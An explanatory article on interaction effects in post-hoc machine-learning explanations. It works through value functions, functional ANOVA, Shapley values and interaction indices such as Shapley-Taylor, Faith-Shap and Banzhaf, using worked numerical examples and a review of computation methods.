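# Interaction effects in post-hoc explanations of machine-learning predictions

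## What an interaction is and what an explanation method reports

A machine-learning model takes a set of inputs, called features, such as a patient's age or the words of a review, and returns a prediction. Many of the most accurate models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, have internals too intricate for anyone to read directly, so researchers use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's behaviour computed after training from its inputs and outputs or from its internals. A post-hoc explanation is usually a list of attributions, numbers that each assign part of a prediction, or of the model's overall behaviour, to a feature or group of features.

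Such a list is easy to read when each feature acts by itself. It causes problems when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) give the example of the phrase "not good". The two words together make a film review negative, but a list with one number per word has no entry for the pair. They noted that the most popular explanation methods all scored features one at a time.

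### Additive models and departures from them

An additive model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature:

$$g(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$$

An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, so a change in one feature moves the output by the same amount whatever the other features are. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) calls these component functions main effects, and calls any function that cannot be written as such a sum an interaction. The simplest departure from additivity is a product term, as in $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_1x_2$, but $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$ also contains an interaction, because it does not equal any sum of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_2$. Under the usual test for larger groups, given by Tsang and colleagues, a function contains an interaction among a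 set of features if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set.

Suppose a model predicts a person's risk of an illness from two yes-or-no factors, A and B. Factor A alone raises the predicted risk by 2 percentage points, B alone raises it by 2, and the two together raise it by 9. An additive model with the same individual effects would give 4. The other 9 − 2 − 2 = 5 points are the interaction effect, the part of the joint effect left after subtracting the lower-order effects. If a and b equal 1 when the corresponding factor is present and 0 when it is absent, the model is f(a, b) = 2a + 2b + 5ab.

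Anyone who changes one factor at a time, starting from a person with neither, sees 2 both times and never sees the 5. The statistician Ronald Fisher made this point about field trials in the 1920s, and it also applies to probing a model. He argued that only a factorial design, which tests every combination of the factors, gives information about interactions.

The interaction of 5 also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a person with neither factor has a risk of 1 per cent, so that the four risks are 1, 3, 3 and 10 per cent. Each factor alone triples the risk, and two triplings would give 9 per cent. The model gives 10, so on a ratio scale the interaction almost disappears. The same problem arises in epidemiology with smoking and asbestos. In a large 1979 study of American insulation workers, exposed smokers had 53 times the reference risk of lung cancer. *Asbestos, Smoking and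 Lung Cancer* splits this 53 into 1 for the base risk, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the interaction. Yet the separate risk ratios, 10.85 and 5.17, multiply to about 56, so the joint risk is no higher than multiplication alone would predict. A meta-analysis of 17 studies, *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, found much smaller joint risks but the same dependence on scale, with the two exposures together having more than the sum of their separate effects and no more than the product.

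The choice of scale matters in machine learning because many classifiers compute log-odds and then convert them to a probability. A model that is additive in log-odds will generally show interactions in probability. An interaction score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which output it refers to.

### What the model predicts when it knows only some features

To assign credit to feature A, a method has to compare the model's output when A is known with its output when A is unknown. But a trained model needs a value for every feature. A value function, $v(S)$, is a rule that gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are treated as known. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) organises a wide range of explanation methods around three such rules. Here $x_S$ denotes the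 known values and $X_{-S}$ the remaining features, which vary over the population.

- Baseline replacement puts fixed values $b$ into the empty slots: $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{-S})$.
- Marginal replacement draws the missing values from the population without regard to the known ones and averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$.
- Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that share the known values: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

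In the two-factor example, suppose 40 per cent of the population has both factors, 40 per cent has neither, 10 per cent has only A and 10 per cent has only B. The person whose prediction is being explained has both, and the method uses only the value of A. With "neither factor" as the baseline, B counts as absent and the output is 2. Under marginal replacement, B is present half the time, because half the population has it, and the output is the average of 2 and 9, or 5.5. Under conditional replacement, B is present 80 per cent of the time, because 80 per cent of people with A also have B, and the output is 7.6.

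None of the three is an error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that the marginal version, which it calls interventional, describes what would happen to the prediction if one forced a feature to another value, while the conditional version describes how the expected prediction changes once one observes the feature. It also reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations that real data never contain. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) favors neither version in general and ties the choice to the application, which seems right, provided that whoever reports the numbers also reports which version they used.

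*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the common practice of using an all-zero baseline, because zero can be an arbitrary value. For example, nobody has a height of zero, and which gender a dataset codes as zero is a convention.

### From the value function to main effects and interactions

Once a value function is in place, the split into main effects and interactions is mechanical. The functional ANOVA (the name comes from the analysis of variance in statistics) writes the model's output as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on. It builds the pieces from the bottom up:

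$$f_S(x) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x)$$

Each effect is the prediction averaged over the unknown features, minus all lower-order effects. With the baseline rule, the constant is 0, the main effect of A is 2 − 0 = 2, that of B is also 2, and the interaction is 9 − 0 − 2 − 2 = 5. By construction, the pieces add up to the prediction. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, for a single prediction, each piece equals what game theorists call a Möbius coefficient or Harsanyi dividend. The name "pure interaction" also fits, because the number is the part of a feature set's contribution that no smaller subset accounts for.

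Running the recursion with all three value functions, for the same model and the same person, gives the following.

| | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Output with only A known (same for B) | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Main effect of A (same for B) | 2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Interaction of A and B | 5 | 2 | −2.2 |
| Shapley value of A (same for B) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

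In every column, the constant, the two main effects and the interaction add up to 9, but the interaction is 5, 2 or −2.2 depending on the column. It is negative under the conditional rule because B is likely when A is present, so each main effect already includes part of the joint effect. The constant and main effects then add up to 11.2, which is 2.2 more than the total. If the two factors were independent and each still present in half the population, the marginal and conditional columns would agree, with an interaction of 1.25.

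### The Shapley value

The last row of the table holds the number that most users actually see. A model with 20 features has more than a million subsets of features, and a full functional ANOVA has a term for each. The Shapley value condenses them into one number per feature. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners; here the features are the partners and the prediction is the proceeds. For feature $i$ among $d$ features,

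$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the set of all features. The weights have a simple reading, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) spells out: put the features in a random order, make them known one by one, and record how much the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. Its average over all orders is the Shapley value. In the two-factor example, on the baseline rule, A adds 2 if it comes first and 7 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 4.5. So is B's, and the two sum to 9.

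The recursion gives the same number. A feature's Shapley value equals its main effect plus an equal share of every pure interaction it belongs to, which for factor A is 2 + 5/2 = 4.5. So 2.5 of factor A's 4.5 points depend on B also being present, but the attribution doesn't show this. A second model in which each factor adds 4.5 points by itself, with no interaction, would produce the same two attributions for this person. The difference matters when someone acts on the attributions. In the first model, removing factor A lowers the prediction by 7 for a person who has both factors and by 2 for a person who has only A, but in neither case by 4.5.

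Fumagalli and colleagues call these three figures the pure effect (2), which excludes interactions, the full effect (7), which includes them fully, and the partial effect (4.5), which includes a share of them. Equal sharing is a fairness convention that follows from a short list of axioms, including that attributions sum to the whole and that interchangeable features receive equal credit. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them. Fairness between features may not be what a doctor or an auditor wants to know about. SHAP interaction values restore part of the lost detail by splitting each feature's Shapley value into a main effect and pairwise shares.

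### One prediction or the whole model

Everything so far has concerned one person, which makes it a local explanation. A global explanation summarises the model over a population. The best-known example is partial dependence: set a feature to a given value for everyone, let the other features keep their observed values, and average the predictions. In the population above, the average is 1 with A absent and 5.5 with A present, so A appears to raise risk by 4.5 points. For the half of the population without B, though, the true figure is 2, and for the half with B it is 7. Nobody has an effect of 4.5. (That the figure matches the Shapley value is an accident of B being present in exactly half the population.)

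Averaging can hide an effect. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated an outcome that falls by 6 for each unit increase in one feature when a second feature is negative, and rises by 6 otherwise. They trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, and its partial dependence curve for the first feature was almost flat. Plotting one curve per case instead of the average revealed the two opposite slopes. Other global methods measure how much the model's output varies with a set of features, or how much accuracy the model loses without them. These methods also require a choice about how to attribute joint effects.

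### Interaction and correlation

Interaction is a property of how an outcome depends on the features, which is different from correlation, or statistical dependence more broadly, between the features themselves. Readers often confuse the two and take "these features interact" to mean "these features go together in the data". In the example, the term 5ab stays the same whether or not people with A tend to have B.

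Interaction and correlation between features can mask each other in measurements of predictive power. König and colleagues compare two simulated worlds. In the first, the outcome is $X_1 + X_2$ and the features are independent. In the second, the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$ and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both worlds, the best possible predictor accounts for half the variance of the outcome with either feature alone and all of it with both, so the features appear to contribute separately. In the second world, the interaction adds predictive power that only the pair has, but the correlation makes the features partly redundant, and the two effects cancel exactly. An importance score based only on the predictive power of subsets of features therefore cannot distinguish these worlds.

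### Accurate, faithful to the model, true of the world

To ask whether one can trust an interaction score is to ask at least three things.

One question is whether the computation is accurate. Most software estimates averages from a sample, which adds noise. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) quantified this noise for partial dependence in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. The sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of cases. Once the curves are centred, it comes entirely from interactions, so a feature that interacts with no other feature in the model has none. Interactions therefore make even the average effect harder to estimate. This error is easy to detect by repeating the calculation on fresh samples, and easy to reduce by using more cases.

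Another question is whether the number describes the fitted model. Even a correctly calculated number may not, if the value function also depends on something outside the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives a linear model that ignores one feature because its coefficient is zero. That feature's conditional Shapley value was still as high as that of a correlated feature the model did use. The result is defensible as a statement about which features carry information, but false as a statement about how the model works.

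The remaining question is whether the number describes the data-generating process, the real or simulated mechanism behind the data. Molnar and colleagues fitted several models to data from the formula $X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise. One was a linear regression, which could not represent the relationship. Any sound interaction score for a purely linear model is zero, which would be accurate and faithful to the model but would miss the largest term in the formula. They also show the opposite failure. They trained a boosted-tree model on 20 pure-noise features to predict a target that was also noise. The model used many of the features, so global Shapley scores gave them importance. Those scores described the model correctly, even though the features had no real relationship to the target.

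Refitting the model partly helps to tell these cases apart. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes explaining one fixed model from explanations that also account for variation between models fitted to different samples. An interaction that appears in only some refits is poor evidence about the world, but one that persists may still reflect a bias that all the fits share, as it would with the linear regression.

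Even a model that matches the data perfectly has learned associations, and a causal interaction is a stronger claim. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, reserve the word interaction for the causal effect of intervening on two exposures. If the interest lies in intervening on one exposure, and in how its effect differs across groups, they speak of effect modification. The arithmetic looks familiar. Let $Y(a,b)$ be the outcome a person would have if someone set the two factors to a and b. The causal interaction is then

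$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

which is the 9 − 2 − 2 + 0 of the example with outcomes under intervention in place of predictions. No one ever observes all four for the same person. An analyst has to infer averages of them from an experiment or from assumptions about what causes what, and a predictive model contains neither.

Suppose that factors A and B are both symptoms of an advanced stage of the illness. The model would be right to predict a high risk for people with both, and its interaction of 5 could be accurate, stable and true of the population, but treating symptom A would not lower anyone's risk. Molnar and colleagues built a case of this kind with five features, only two of which caused the outcome. A linear model fitted the data well and gave all five features coefficients of nearly equal size. They do allow a causal reading of partial dependence if the model predicts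 well and the other features are a valid adjustment set, meaning that holding them fixed removes the confounding between the feature and the outcome without blocking or distorting the effect. The first condition can be checked with test data, but the second requires knowledge of the causal structure, which has to come from outside the model.

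## The mathematics of local interaction scores

With two features there is only one interaction, and the main local methods give it the same size. In the two-factor risk model, they all put the baseline interaction of A and B at 5. Their results diverge when three or more features act jointly and the explanation has entries only for single features and pairs. The joint effect is still part of the prediction, so those entries must include it if the scores are to sum to the prediction.

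### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

Write $m(R)$ for the pure interaction of a set of features $R$, counting a main effect as the case of a single feature. The value function is then a sum of pure interactions:

$$v(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} m(R)$$

Each term works like a switch. It adds $m(R)$ once every feature in $R$ is known, and nothing before that. In the random orders over which the Shapley value averages, the term moves the output only when the last member of $R$ arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. Each member therefore earns $m(R)/|R|$ on average, and features outside $R$ earn nothing. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so

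$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{m(R)}{|R|}$$

The model $f = 10x_1x_2x_3$, explained at the point (1,1,1) with (0,0,0) as the baseline, outputs 10 when all three features are known and 0 otherwise. The only pure interaction is therefore $m(\{1,2,3\}) = 10$, and each feature's Shapley value is 10/3, or about 3.33.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) noted in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that, under this formula, a feature can take part in several interactions and still have a Shapley value of zero if the interactions have different signs.

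A little evidence suggests that people find equal shares natural. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 online workers a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a disease risk from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points. An equal split was the most common answer. But the two symptoms played the same role in that tree, so the study provides little evidence about less symmetrical cases.

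Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to splitting an interaction equally between features because this doesn't account for how the interaction builds up between the baseline and the explained point. They divide each feature's move into small steps and apply the Shapley value to the steps. For the function $x_1^2x_2$, moving from (0,0) to (1,1), the ordinary Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. As the steps get finer, the shares under their rule approach 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$. On a German credit dataset, their rule changed the priority ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases. The rule needs model outputs at intermediate values, which a yes-or-no feature doesn't have, so for categorical features they mix the outputs at the two ends.

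### The Shapley interaction index

Instead of dividing an interaction among single features, one can score the pair itself. The basic quantity is the discrete derivative, which measures the interaction of two features when the features in some other set $T$ are already known:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

With $T$ empty, this is the pure interaction. In the three-way product, $\Delta_{12}$ is 0 when $x_3$ is unknown and 10 when it is known. For a larger set $S$, the same alternating sum runs over all its subsets:

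$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L)$$

In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index as an average of the discrete derivative over all contexts $T$:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|S|-|T|)!}{(d-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S(T)$$

The weights sum to the same total for each context size. A pair in the three-way product has two context sizes, zero and one, so its index is (0 + 10)/2 = 5. In terms of pure interactions, each set $R$ that contains $S$ contributes $m(R)/(|R|-|S|+1)$ to the index.

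Four axioms determine this index, given that it equals the Shapley value for single features. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores. Symmetry means that interchangeable features get equal scores, and the dummy axiom gives zero to any set containing a feature that never changes the output. The recursive axiom relates each order of interaction to the one below. For a pair, the interaction of $i$ and $j$ is the Shapley value of $i$ when $j is always present minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always absent. In the three-way product, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 5 when $x_2$ is present and 0 when it is absent, so the interaction score is again 5.

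A score of 5 therefore has a clear meaning for one pair, but adding up all the scores gives nothing useful. The three Shapley values already sum to the prediction of 10, and the three pairs add 15 and the triple 10, for a total of 35.

Averaging over contexts can also hide an interaction completely. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, discuss a rule that outputs 1 when at least $k$ of $n$ features are present. Suppose an alarm goes off when a patient has at least three of five warning signs, and the patient has all five. If one other sign is known, a pair of signs sets off the alarm where neither would alone, so the discrete derivative is +1. If two others are known, either member of the pair is enough and the second is redundant, so the derivative is −1. If none or all three of the others are known, it is 0. The index averages 0, +1, −1 and 0, so every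 pair scores zero, as in an additive model, even though no single sign can set off the alarm.

SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, put the pairwise index into a matrix. Each pair's score is split between two cells, $\Phi_{ij} = \Phi_{ji} = I(\{i,j\})/2$, and the diagonal holds what remains of the Shapley value:

$$\Phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{ij}$$

Each row of the matrix sums to one feature's Shapley value, and the whole matrix sums to the prediction minus its reference value. Lundberg and colleagues call the diagonal entries main effects. For the three-way product, each off-diagonal entry is 2.5 and each diagonal entry is 3.33 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −1.67. The diagonal entries are negative, even though no feature ever lowers the output, because the three pairs, at 5 each, total 15, which is more than the whole prediction.

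### Three ways to make the scores add up

Efficiency is the axiom that the scores sum to the prediction minus its reference value. For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. When pairs are scored too, these axioms no longer determine the scores uniquely. In the three-way product, symmetry requires all main effects to have the same score $a$ and all pairs the same score $b$, and efficiency requires $3a + 3b = 10$. Infinitely many values of $a$ and $b$ satisfy this equation, so each method needs a further rule to choose among them.

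The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP interaction values to any maximum order $n$. They keep the Shapley interaction index for sets of size $n$ and correct the smaller sets so that the total comes out right:

$$\Phi^n_S = \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq D \setminus S \\ |K| \le n-|S|}} B_{|K|}\, I(S \cup K)$$

The $B$ are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. At order one, the formula returns the Shapley values. At order two, it subtracts half of each pairwise index from the main effect, as the SHAP matrix does, and reports each pair once at full size. Written out in pure interactions, the order-two main effect is

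$$\Phi^2_i = m(\{i\}) + \sum_{R \ni i,\ |R| \ge 3} \left(\frac{1}{|R|} - \frac{1}{2}\right) m(R)$$

The coefficient is −1/6 for a triple and −1/4 for a set of four, and it approaches −1/2 for large sets. Positive higher-order interactions therefore make the reported main effects lower than the pure ones. For the product, the order-three corrections bring each feature's value to −1.67 + 10/6 = 0 and each pair's value to 5 − 10/2 = 0, and the triple gets the full 10. In general, when $n$ equals the number of features, the n-Shapley values are the pure interactions.

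The Shapley-Taylor index, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), leaves every set below the maximum order $n$ with its pure interaction and puts everything else into the top order:

$$I^{ST}(S) = \begin{cases} \Delta_S(\emptyset) & |S| < n \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus S} \frac{|S|\,|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\, \Delta_S(T) & |S| = n \end{cases}$$

The Shapley-Taylor index adds the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, a pure interaction above the maximum order contributes nothing to sets below the maximum order. Given symmetry and efficiency, the interaction must then be split equally among its subsets of the maximum order. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares this with a Taylor series, in which each lower term covers only its own order and the last term, the remainder, includes all higher orders.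 For the three-way product with a maximum order of two, each main effect is 0 and each pair gets 10/3 ≈ 3.33.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, considered both the recursive and the distribution axiom less natural than the original four, and used a requirement of fit instead. Anyone who has scores $\mathcal{E}_T$ for all sets up to size $n$ can use them to approximate the value function, by adding up the scores of all sets inside $S$. Faith-Shap chooses the scores with the smallest weighted squared error:

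$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq D} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le n} \mathcal{E}_T\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The fit must be exact when no features are known and when all are. With $n = 1$, this regression yields the ordinary Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues proved that, for higher orders, Faith-Shap is the only index of this regression type that satisfies the linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms.

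The negative main effect in the three-way product comes from the regression. The true output is 0 with one feature known, 0 with two and 10 with three. Faith-Shap's main effects of −1.67 and pair scores of 5 give −1.67, 1.67 and 10. The Shapley-Taylor scores give 0, 3.33 and 10, which is exact for one feature but twice as far off for two. The sum of squared errors over the six partial sets is 16.7 for Faith-Shap and 33.3 for Shapley-Taylor. The main effect of −1.67 is a coefficient in a fit that accepts some error on one-feature sets to reduce the error on two-feature sets. It should not be read as the effect of $x_1$ by itself, which is 0.

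The n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give the same scores in this example, but not in general. The table shows the scores after adding a four-way product, $10x_1x_2x_3x_4$, to the example, again with all scores limited to pairs.

| | Three-way: each main effect | Three-way: each pair | Four-way: each main effect | Four-way: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | −1.67 | 5 | −2.5 | 3.33 |
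| Faith-Shap | −1.67 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 1.67 |

In every row, the scores for each product sum to 10. All the scores are exact, meaning they contain no sampling error and follow their definitions exactly. They differ only in where they include a term that has no entry of its own in the explanation.

The choice of index can reverse the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people that no one can do alone. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because people get in each other's way. All 11 together produce 5.5 units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, and n-Shapley values give each person 0.5 and each pair 0.

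All three pair scores are averages of the same discrete derivative. The derivative is +1.9 when the two people work alone, −1.1 when one other person is already there, and −0.1 in every larger group. Shapley-Taylor gives the most weight to small contexts, the Shapley interaction index weights all sizes equally, and Faith-Shap gives the most weight to middle sizes. Tsai and colleagues consider the negative sign correct, and the derivative is negative at nine of the ten context sizes. Someone who wants to know whether two people can do the job at all would need the +1.9, which none of the three scores gives.

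This suggests choosing among the three methods by how the scores will be used. Faith-Shap is the best supported when the scores must approximate the model over many subsets of features. Shapley-Taylor is better when readers will interpret the main effects as changes from the baseline, provided they also know that the pair scores contain whatever the main effects leave out. On the alarm rule, Faith-Shap does no better than the n-Shapley values, because both give each sign 0.2 and each pair 0.

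### When the choice of index stops mattering

If no pure interaction exceeds the chosen order, the three methods have no higher-order interactions to distribute, so they all return the pure interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg proved this for generalised additive models, which are sums of functions of a few features each. If no function in the sum involves more than $n$ features, then the n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of order $n$ are all equal, and they recover the model as such a sum. For $n = 1$, ordinary Shapley values therefore recover a purely additive model exactly, however curved its component functions are. As a check, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. The values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

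The theorem requires marginal replacement, or conditional replacement with independent features. Under marginal replacement, a term that uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$ has the same average whether or not $x_3$ is known, so it cannot create an interaction with $x_3$. That average can change under conditional replacement if $x_3$ is correlated with $x_1$ or $x_2$, because knowing $x_3$ then changes what one expects of them.

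One counterexample is the sum $x_1 + x_2$, where the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional rule gives main effects of $(1+\rho)x_1$ and $(1+\rho)x_2$ and an interaction of $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$. At the point (2, 0) with $\rho = 0.5$, the main effects are 3 and 0 and the interaction is −1. The Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5, although the terms in the sum are 2 and 0.

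Even when the indices agree, the scores still depend on the value function. The two-factor risk model has no interaction beyond the pair, yet its interaction score was 5 with a baseline and 2 under marginal replacement. Bordt and von Luxburg show that this dependence is unavoidable, because a function with interactions has many valid decompositions into components, each corresponding to its own value function. The theorem guarantees recovery of one such decomposition, and the value function determines which one.

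For fitted models, the condition on the order is often the harder one to meet. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions of very high order. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training cases, also had a high degree of interaction, even though they tended to be less accurate than additive models. If raising $n$ changes the scores, the model has higher-order interactions, but unchanged scores do not rule them out. The alarm rule, for example, has identical scores at orders one and two, although it consists entirely of interactions.

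### The merged-feature problem

A dataset can encode the same information in one column or in two. Patel and colleagues argue that this choice should not affect an explanation, so if someone merges features $i$ and $j$, the merged feature's interaction with a third feature should equal the sum of the interactions that $i$ and $j$ each had with that third feature. They call this property generalised 2-efficiency, and the Shapley interaction index does not satisfy it.

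Patel and colleagues tested the index on a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The data contain education twice, as a category and as a number that encodes the same category. For one person, the interaction with marital status was −0.032 for the first column and 0.123 for the second. Merging the columns should have given the sum of these scores, 0.091, but it gave 0.161. (The running text prints the first score as −0.32, but the table has −0.032, and only that value fits the sum.) In all five cases they report for marital status, merging made the interaction larger in size than expected. They picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the problem occurs in a trained model but not how often.

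The discrepancy follows from the formula for the index. In the four-way product, $x_1$ has an interaction of 3.33 with each of $x_2$ and $x_3$, for a total of 6.67. Merging $x_2$ and $x_3$ produces a three-way product, in which every pair has an interaction of 5. The model and the prediction are unchanged, but the interaction falls by a quarter because there are fewer columns. In the three-way product, the same merger doesn't change the total interaction of $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$, which is 5 + 5 before and 10 after, but the combined Shapley value of $x_2$ and $x_3$ falls from 6.67 to 5.

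The remedy that Patel and colleagues propose is the Banzhaf interaction index, also from game theory. It gives every context the same weight, where the Shapley version gives every size of context the same weight:

$$I^{B}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{d-|S|}} \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus S} \Delta_S(T)$$

A pure interaction of $R$ then contributes $m(R)/2^{|R|-|S|}$ to each subset $S$. Merging two members of $R$ halves the denominator, so one share of double the size replaces the two old ones. Patel and colleagues prove that this index is the only one with symmetry, generalised 2-efficiency and two further properties. The first, monotonicity, requires a set's score to rise if its discrete derivative rises in some context and falls in none. The second sets the score of the full feature set equal to its pure interaction.

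Banzhaf values do not satisfy efficiency. In the three-way product, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 2.5, so the three sum to 7.5 instead of 10. A regression version, which Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf, also falls short at order two, where a constant of 1.25, three main effects of −2.5 each and three pairwise effects of 5 each total 8.75. None of the five indices that Tsai and colleagues compare has both efficiency and generalised 2-efficiency. Patel and colleagues also note that exact computation remains intractable when there are many features, and that a more detailed explanation reveals more about the model and possibly about its training data.

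The Banzhaf index is unsuitable if the scores must account for a whole prediction. Its stability matters more if the columns are arbitrary, for example because software can treat "isn't" as one token or two. Merging duplicate columns, such as the two for education, before computing any scores avoids part of the problem, whichever index one uses.

### Computing the scores

Computing interaction scores exactly for an arbitrary model requires the value function for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features. The indices differ only in how they combine these values. Under marginal replacement, each value is an average over background cases, so with 20 features and 1,000 background cases, explaining one prediction requires about a billion others. If the value function contains no pure interaction above a small, known order, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of features,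 because most of the terms are zero.

When there are too many features to evaluate every subset, analysts sample. Permutation methods draw random orders of the features, record the discrete derivatives and average them. Regression methods draw random subsets and fit the scores by least squares, which suits Faith-Shap because it is defined as a regression. Tsai and colleagues counted how many evaluations each approach needed to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. For film reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap needed 887 evaluations, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. For a bank marketing dataset with 17 features, which have 131,072 possible subsets, the figures were 894, 7,368 and 10,422.

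That comparison mixes differences between the indices with differences between estimation methods, since it used regularised regression for Faith-Shap and permutation sampling for the other two. It also measured error as the distance from each index's own exact value, so the counts show how much computation a score takes, not how well it describes the model. Estimators for the other indices have since improved. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) offers a sampling method for interactions of any order, and the later KernelSHAP-IQ uses regression to estimate the Shapley interaction index.

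Even when every subset is evaluated, the background averages are noisy. Bordt and von Luxburg measured this noise with checkerboard functions, whose output depends on $k$ features jointly and on no smaller group. With too few background samples, the estimates contained lower-order effects that do not exist. These disappeared for $k = 3$ as the sample grew. The interaction was also detectable for $k = 7$, but even a million samples per evaluation were not enough to measure it precisely. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, 500 samples produced spurious interactions of order four and five. Using 5,000 samples gave nearly the same overall picture as using all 133,549 training cases, though many of the small coefficients were still imprecise.

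Decision trees allow faster computation because a tree has a limited number of leaves, and each leaf depends only on the features along its path. Where a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues follows both branches and weights them by their share of the training cases. As it descends, it tracks, by subset size, what proportion of all feature subsets would reach each leaf. This reduces the work from $O(TL2^M)$ to $O(TLD^2)$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, where $M$ is the number of features. The computation took 0.08 seconds for an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features.

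For SHAP interaction values, the algorithm runs twice per feature, once with that feature fixed as present and once as absent, and takes the difference. The running time is $O(TMLD^2)$. The ensemble with 100 features needs 200 runs, or roughly 16 seconds at the same speed. The values are "exact" in the sense that the algorithm computes the sum over subsets exactly. The tree's branch weights only approximate conditional replacement, and treating unknown features differently would give different values.

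Exact algorithms now exist for more types of model. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, cite methods for linear models, Gaussian processes, certain kernel models and graph neural networks, as well as TreeSHAP-IQ, which extends the tree algorithm to interactions. Another recent approach fits an auxiliary model to the value function and computes the scores from it. Witter and colleagues treat the case where the analyst has a causal graph and the value function is the expected outcome after intervening on the chosen variables. Many interventions are then redundant, because one variable blocks all the paths from others to the outcome. Their algorithm needs only one evaluation for each group of equivalent interventions, although there are still $2^d$ groups in the worst case. It also extends to the Shapley interaction index.

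The open-source Python library described in *shapiq* (2024) implements most of these indices. The library abbreviates the Shapley interaction index as SII, n-Shapley values as k-SII, Shapley-Taylor as STII and Faith-Shap as FSII. The user chooses an index, a maximum order and an estimator, but not every combination works. KernelSHAP-IQ estimates only SII and k-SII, and the general sampling methods estimate FSII only at the top order. An analyst who wants Faith-Shap main effects as well as pairwise interactions therefore needs the regression estimator.

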